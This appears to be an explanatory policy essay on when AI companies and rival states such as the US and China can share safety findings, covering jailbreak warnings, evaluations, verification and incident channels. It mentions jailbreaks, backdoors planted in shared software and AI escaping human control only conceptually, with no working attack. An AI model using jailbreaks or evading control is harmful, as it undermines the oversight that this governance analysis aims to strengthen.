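These rules covered commercially important research in general, but they also seem to have affected safety findings. DeepMind blocked some papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' models to avoid appearing hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

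All these accounts depend on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm each other. They also leave open whether DeepMind warned the affected companies privately. If it did, those companies could still fix the flaws, and only outside researchers and the public would have gone without the information.

### Safety research that companies keep to themselves

Current and former staff have given different accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, as saying that most of its safety work wasn't published. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company published most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and bioweapons. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance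 to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

Two Anthropic employees described a more open policy. In late 2023, one told the essay's author that Anthropic published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another later said that researchers were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it. The essay names neither employee, and employees have some reason to speak well of their company.

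The essay defines "safety hoarding" as a company withholding important safety research for commercial gain. A company might do this, for example, because business customers may pay more for the only model that reliably follows instructions, or because it would have an advantage if a new law required safety measures it already used. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's own models lack it.

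The essay concedes that more innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and publishing details of a successful attack could help criminals. Some researchers also worry that future models will train on papers about AI misbehaviour and learn to behave the same way.

There is better evidence that makers of self-driving cars hoard safety knowledge. In a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, cited in the essay, people in that industry described such knowledge as a private competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. AI companies may have a weaker motive to hoard for now, because customers can see a safety failure in a self-driving car more easily than a flaw in a chatbot's training.

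The essay also points out that the Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't appear to cover fixes for the problems that members report. All three of the agreement's categories describe problems, although the Forum's later list of shared items did include improved safety protocols, so some remedies do pass between members. Sharing a new jailbreak reveals little about how the company that found it builds products, but a filter that blocks the jailbreak without annoying customers is part of a better product, so a company has more reason to keep the filter to itself.

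### Criteria for cooperation between rival states

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose criteria for governments, with the United States and China as their main example. They consider four dangers of working with a rival:

- The work could advance potentially harmful AI abilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable.
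- It could help the rival more than the country that shares, which matters most to whichever country is ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, researchers who estimate the danger of AI cyberattacks may need to know the weak points of a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides develop.

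They apply these questions to four kinds of technical work, including protocols (written procedures and best practices) and infrastructure (such as shared software and computing power).

| Area | Advances AI abilities everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Creates an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
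| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, without showing each other a model. The remaining danger is that countries and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own industries.

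Verification does well because it checks a claim instead of discovering something new. An inspector who asks only whether a company trained a model on one particular dataset learns yes or no, which is much less than the inspector could learn by asking what data the company used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

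Verification still carries some risk. Someone who counts the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. A country that helps to write the checking software could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it.

Sharing evaluations is riskier because a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about such weapons. Testers also use techniques for getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, which can improve the model itself. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" produced much better answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

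Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research. A joint test for biological dangers might therefore rate as riskier than discussing a protocol everyone already follows, even though the test could save many lives and the discussion would be nearly useless. The ratings also focus more on developing verification methods than on using them. Two countries can design a chip-counting device together long before either lets the other install one.

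### Areas of mutual interest

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a research agenda that scientists from several countries first drew up in April 2025. It applies the idea of "areas of mutual interest" to both companies and states. These areas cover research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, and the first example is risk thresholds. The agenda compares such sharing with that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete but cooperate on aviation safety.

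Boeing and Airbus are from different jurisdictions, which makes them a better comparison for AI than two American companies would be. But the United States and Europe are allies, so the example is less relevant to an American company and a Chinese one.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) changed the 2025 definition to areas where developers face "minimal downside risks" from collaborating, and excludes sensitive intellectual property. This shifted the test from what the sharer gains to what it could lose. A warning about a serious jailbreak might pass the older test but not the newer one, because everyone benefits from fixing the jailbreak, but the warning could do great harm if it leaks.

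The new wording brings the Consensus closer to Bucknall and colleagues, whose work it cites. The Consensus's other examples include shared incident reporting, common protocols for AI agents, and hardware mechanisms that let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. It treats better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared interest and says the work may be critical within months.

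That last example seems to conflict with the moderate risk that Bucknall and colleagues see in evaluations. The two positions are compatible if countries cooperate on testing methods but keep the most dangerous test questions to themselves. The Consensus also describes secure systems that hide a model's parameters from testers and the tests from its developer. Such systems could let rivals test more with less exposure, but developers haven't widely adopted them.

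People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Consensus, and Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on its steering committee. Researchers in rival states therefore agree more than their governments do. But the Consensus sets research priorities and doesn't commit any of these companies to share what they find.

### Six areas judged by both sets of criteria

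The ratings in the next table are judgements, and those for companies assume that both companies are American. In the last four rows, the ratings for states draw on Bucknall and colleagues' ratings of broader categories, with severity scales counted as protocols. Bucknall and colleagues didn't rate jailbreak material or threat-actor intelligence, so those entries come from applying their questions to each.

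| Area | Between competing companies | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak material | Good. A competitor can test and repair its own model, and learns little about the sender's business | Poor while the jailbreak works. The rival could use it against the sender's models, including any that government agencies rely on |
| Threat-actor intelligence | Good for technical signs and fair for customer records. The same people attack several companies, but the law on customer data is unsettled | Poor. It can reveal how intelligence services find attackers, and the rival may employ those attackers |
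| Dangerous-capability tests and their results | Fair for public models and poor for unreleased ones. Results show how good the next product will be | Poor. The tests contain knowledge about weapons, and the results show what the models could do in a conflict |
| Severity scales | Good. They help competitors decide what is urgent without revealing the attack | Good. They codify ideas that both sides already have |
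| Evaluation methods | Good. Companies already publish many of them, though some elicitation techniques also improve products | Fair. Methods for making tests reliable are fairly safe to share, but elicitation techniques for weapons tests are not |
| Verification | Fair for research and poor for inspections. Inspections could reveal chip use and release dates, and companies have little to verify unless they take the legal risk of a joint limit | Good for research and fair for inspections. Both sides can agree in advance what an inspector may see |

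The difference is clearest for jailbreaks, which are riskier to share with a rival state than with a competing company. A company that used a shared jailbreak to attack the sender's model would gain little and would risk being sued and cut off from further warnings. An intelligence service might gain a great deal from the same attack and never admit to it. Governments could exchange jailbreaks more safely once the sender had fixed its own models, but by then the recipient's models might have been exposed for months.

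A jailbreak warning is also less useful to a developer that releases its models' weights, as many Chinese developers do, because the developer can protect its next model but not the copies already in use. By the companies' second test, the case for warning such a developer is weaker than the case for warning OpenAI.

Threat-actor intelligence about criminals is an important exception, because governments sometimes cooperate against criminals who threaten them both. Bucknall and colleagues cite an agreement between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. The two governments might also share intelligence about a gang that used AI to attack hospitals in both countries, as long as neither suspected the other of protecting it.

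The results of dangerous-capability tests are hard for both companies and rival states to share, for different reasons. A company worries about what they reveal about its next product, while a government worries about what a rival's military could learn from them. Sharing only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold would reveal less, but the Forum's members haven't agreed on a common threshold even among themselves.

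The prospects for sharing evaluation methods are better because the two countries already use some of the same ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are converging with American and British practice. It also finds that Chinese developers haven't systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities. Comparing methods would therefore give away little where they already match, and it might help most with these tests.

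Severity scales meet both sets of criteria most easily. The Forum's jailbreak scale is public, so Chinese experts can already read and comment on it. Using a scale is more sensitive than agreeing on one, because a country that reports a critical flaw in a widely used model reveals that it knows about the flaw.

The good rating for verification applies to simple facts, such as how much computing power a developer has used. It is much harder to check whether a model is safe. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science doesn't yet support the talk of verifying and auditing. Companies don't make claims about risk in a standard form that outsiders could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two governments could therefore confirm more easily that both had stopped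 a training run than that both had trained a safe model.

### Why companies and states reach different answers

Competing American companies are subject to the same courts. If Google misused a warning from OpenAI, OpenAI might be able to sue for breach of contract, depending on the unpublished terms of the Forum's agreement. Even if it couldn't, both companies have to obey the same laws on trade secrets and computer crime. The United States and China have no court that can reliably make either keep a promise about AI, so each has to check for itself whether the other is complying. Verification is therefore much more valuable to them than to two companies exchanging jailbreaks.

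The laws that restrict sharing also differ in what they discourage. Under antitrust law, firms can share technical warnings fairly safely, but it is dangerous for them to jointly promise to hold back products.

Export controls and secrecy laws work almost the other way round. They restrict technical information according to who receives it, but they don't stop two governments from agreeing to limit what they do. An American company that can lawfully send Google the details of an advanced hacking technique might need a licence to send the same document to Alibaba. Yet in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and neither side had to explain how its weapons work. The law therefore pushes American companies towards sharing details rather than agreeing joint limits, while rival governments are freer to agree limits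 than to share details.

US export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, so an American company can share a defence with Chinese developers by publishing it for everyone. It can't safely publish a working jailbreak for a dangerous biological task, because terrorists could read it too.

A state also has more to lose if a rival misuses what it shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a finding would prevent harm worth 10 units to the sender. If a company would lose 100 units of business when a competitor misused the finding, it should share as long as the chance of misuse is below 10%. If a state would lose 1,000 units because a rival could disable its power grid, the chance has to be below 1%. A level of trust that is enough for Anthropic and Google could therefore be far too little for the US and Chinese governments.

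The stakes can also favour sharing. If the finding would prevent a disaster, and preventing it is worth 100 units to the state, the state could again accept a 10% chance of misuse. The United States made a similar decision in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

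In that case, the United States shared a remedy with the Soviet Union, but it would hardly have disclosed a weakness in its own bombs. AI companies tend to do the opposite. The Forum's members have an agreement that centers on sharing weaknesses, and they have more commercial reason to keep some of their remedies private. A state that wanted to make a rival's AI safer might therefore start by sharing a good safeguard, provided the safeguard didn't also make the rival's models more capable.

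### Detection of copying as cooperation against a rival

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, but they share signs that someone is copying their models. This exchange passes most of the companies' tests for sharing, because each recipient can search its own records and the signals reveal little about its competitors' products. It would not count as cooperation with a rival under the criteria for states, because all three companies are American. Most of the companies they have publicly accused of copying are Chinese, so the exchange is part of a contest between the United States and China.

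American companies can more easily arrange to share information about copying because they have a common opponent, the same commercial loss to prevent, and encouragement from the US government. None of that would help them share a warning about a biological risk with a Chinese developer. How well they work together on copying is therefore weak evidence of how well rivals in different countries could cooperate.

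Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for the United States and China to work together on shared vulnerabilities, despite their rivalry and American accusations of AI theft. The accusations probably make such cooperation harder. A Chinese developer that American companies have accused of fraud may doubt that a request for safety information is only about safety. An American company may suspect that a Chinese developer asking about jailbreaks wants to get past the defences against copying.

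Both sides would still lose from leaving a dangerous model unprotected. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and the risks from open models cross borders as soon as developers release them. If a Chinese open model can help someone make a pathogen, Americans are also in danger. The companies could reduce suspicion by having one set of contacts for copying and another for severe biological or cyber risks.

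### Whether companies could be a model for states

Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next day, ABC News reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…*, 2026).

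An incident channel, like the Forum's exchange, needs a narrow subject, named people to receive messages, and some agreement on how serious a problem must be before anyone reports it. Two governments could save time by borrowing the parts of the Forum's approach that don't depend on trust, such as separating early warnings from formal incident reports.

Rival states could hardly adopt the Forum's limits on use, because a government can't credibly promise that its intelligence services will ignore what they learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials have recommended AI safety talks partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is sensible for an American audience, but Chinese officials can also read it and may decide to say less.

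A state channel would therefore have to work even if the recipient used everything it heard. Imagine that a Chinese laboratory finds a disguise that gets many models, including American ones, to give advice on growing a dangerous virus. Under an arrangement like the Forum's, it could send the disguise straight to OpenAI. A cautious government might proceed in stages:

1. It tells the other side that a severe biological jailbreak exists and which kinds of model are probably affected.
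2. It has its own developers fix their models.
3. It describes the general method, but leaves out the working prompt and the model's answers.

The American side could start looking for the flaw after the first message and would have a good chance of finding it after the third. Sharing in stages causes delay, however, and criminals might find the same disguise in the meantime. It also depends on a government controlling what its developers disclose, which is more plausible in China than in the United States, where Anthropic warned its competitors in 2024 on its own initiative.

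Companies in the two countries could also try a direct exchange before their governments do. They already meet through projects such as the Singapore Consensus, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies in mutually hostile countries often cooperate for ordinary reasons, such as keeping their products compatible. An American company would need to check export controls first. It could begin by sharing severity scales and methods for making tests more reliable, since these meet both sets of criteria, and wait to share jailbreaks until both sides have kept some smaller promises.

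Companies have more to learn from states about setting a joint limit on the pace of AI development, which Amodei and others want, because it would be more like arms control than like exchanging jailbreaks. They might make embedded evaluators acceptable to each other by following the Open Skies approach and deciding beforehand exactly what an evaluator may measure and report.
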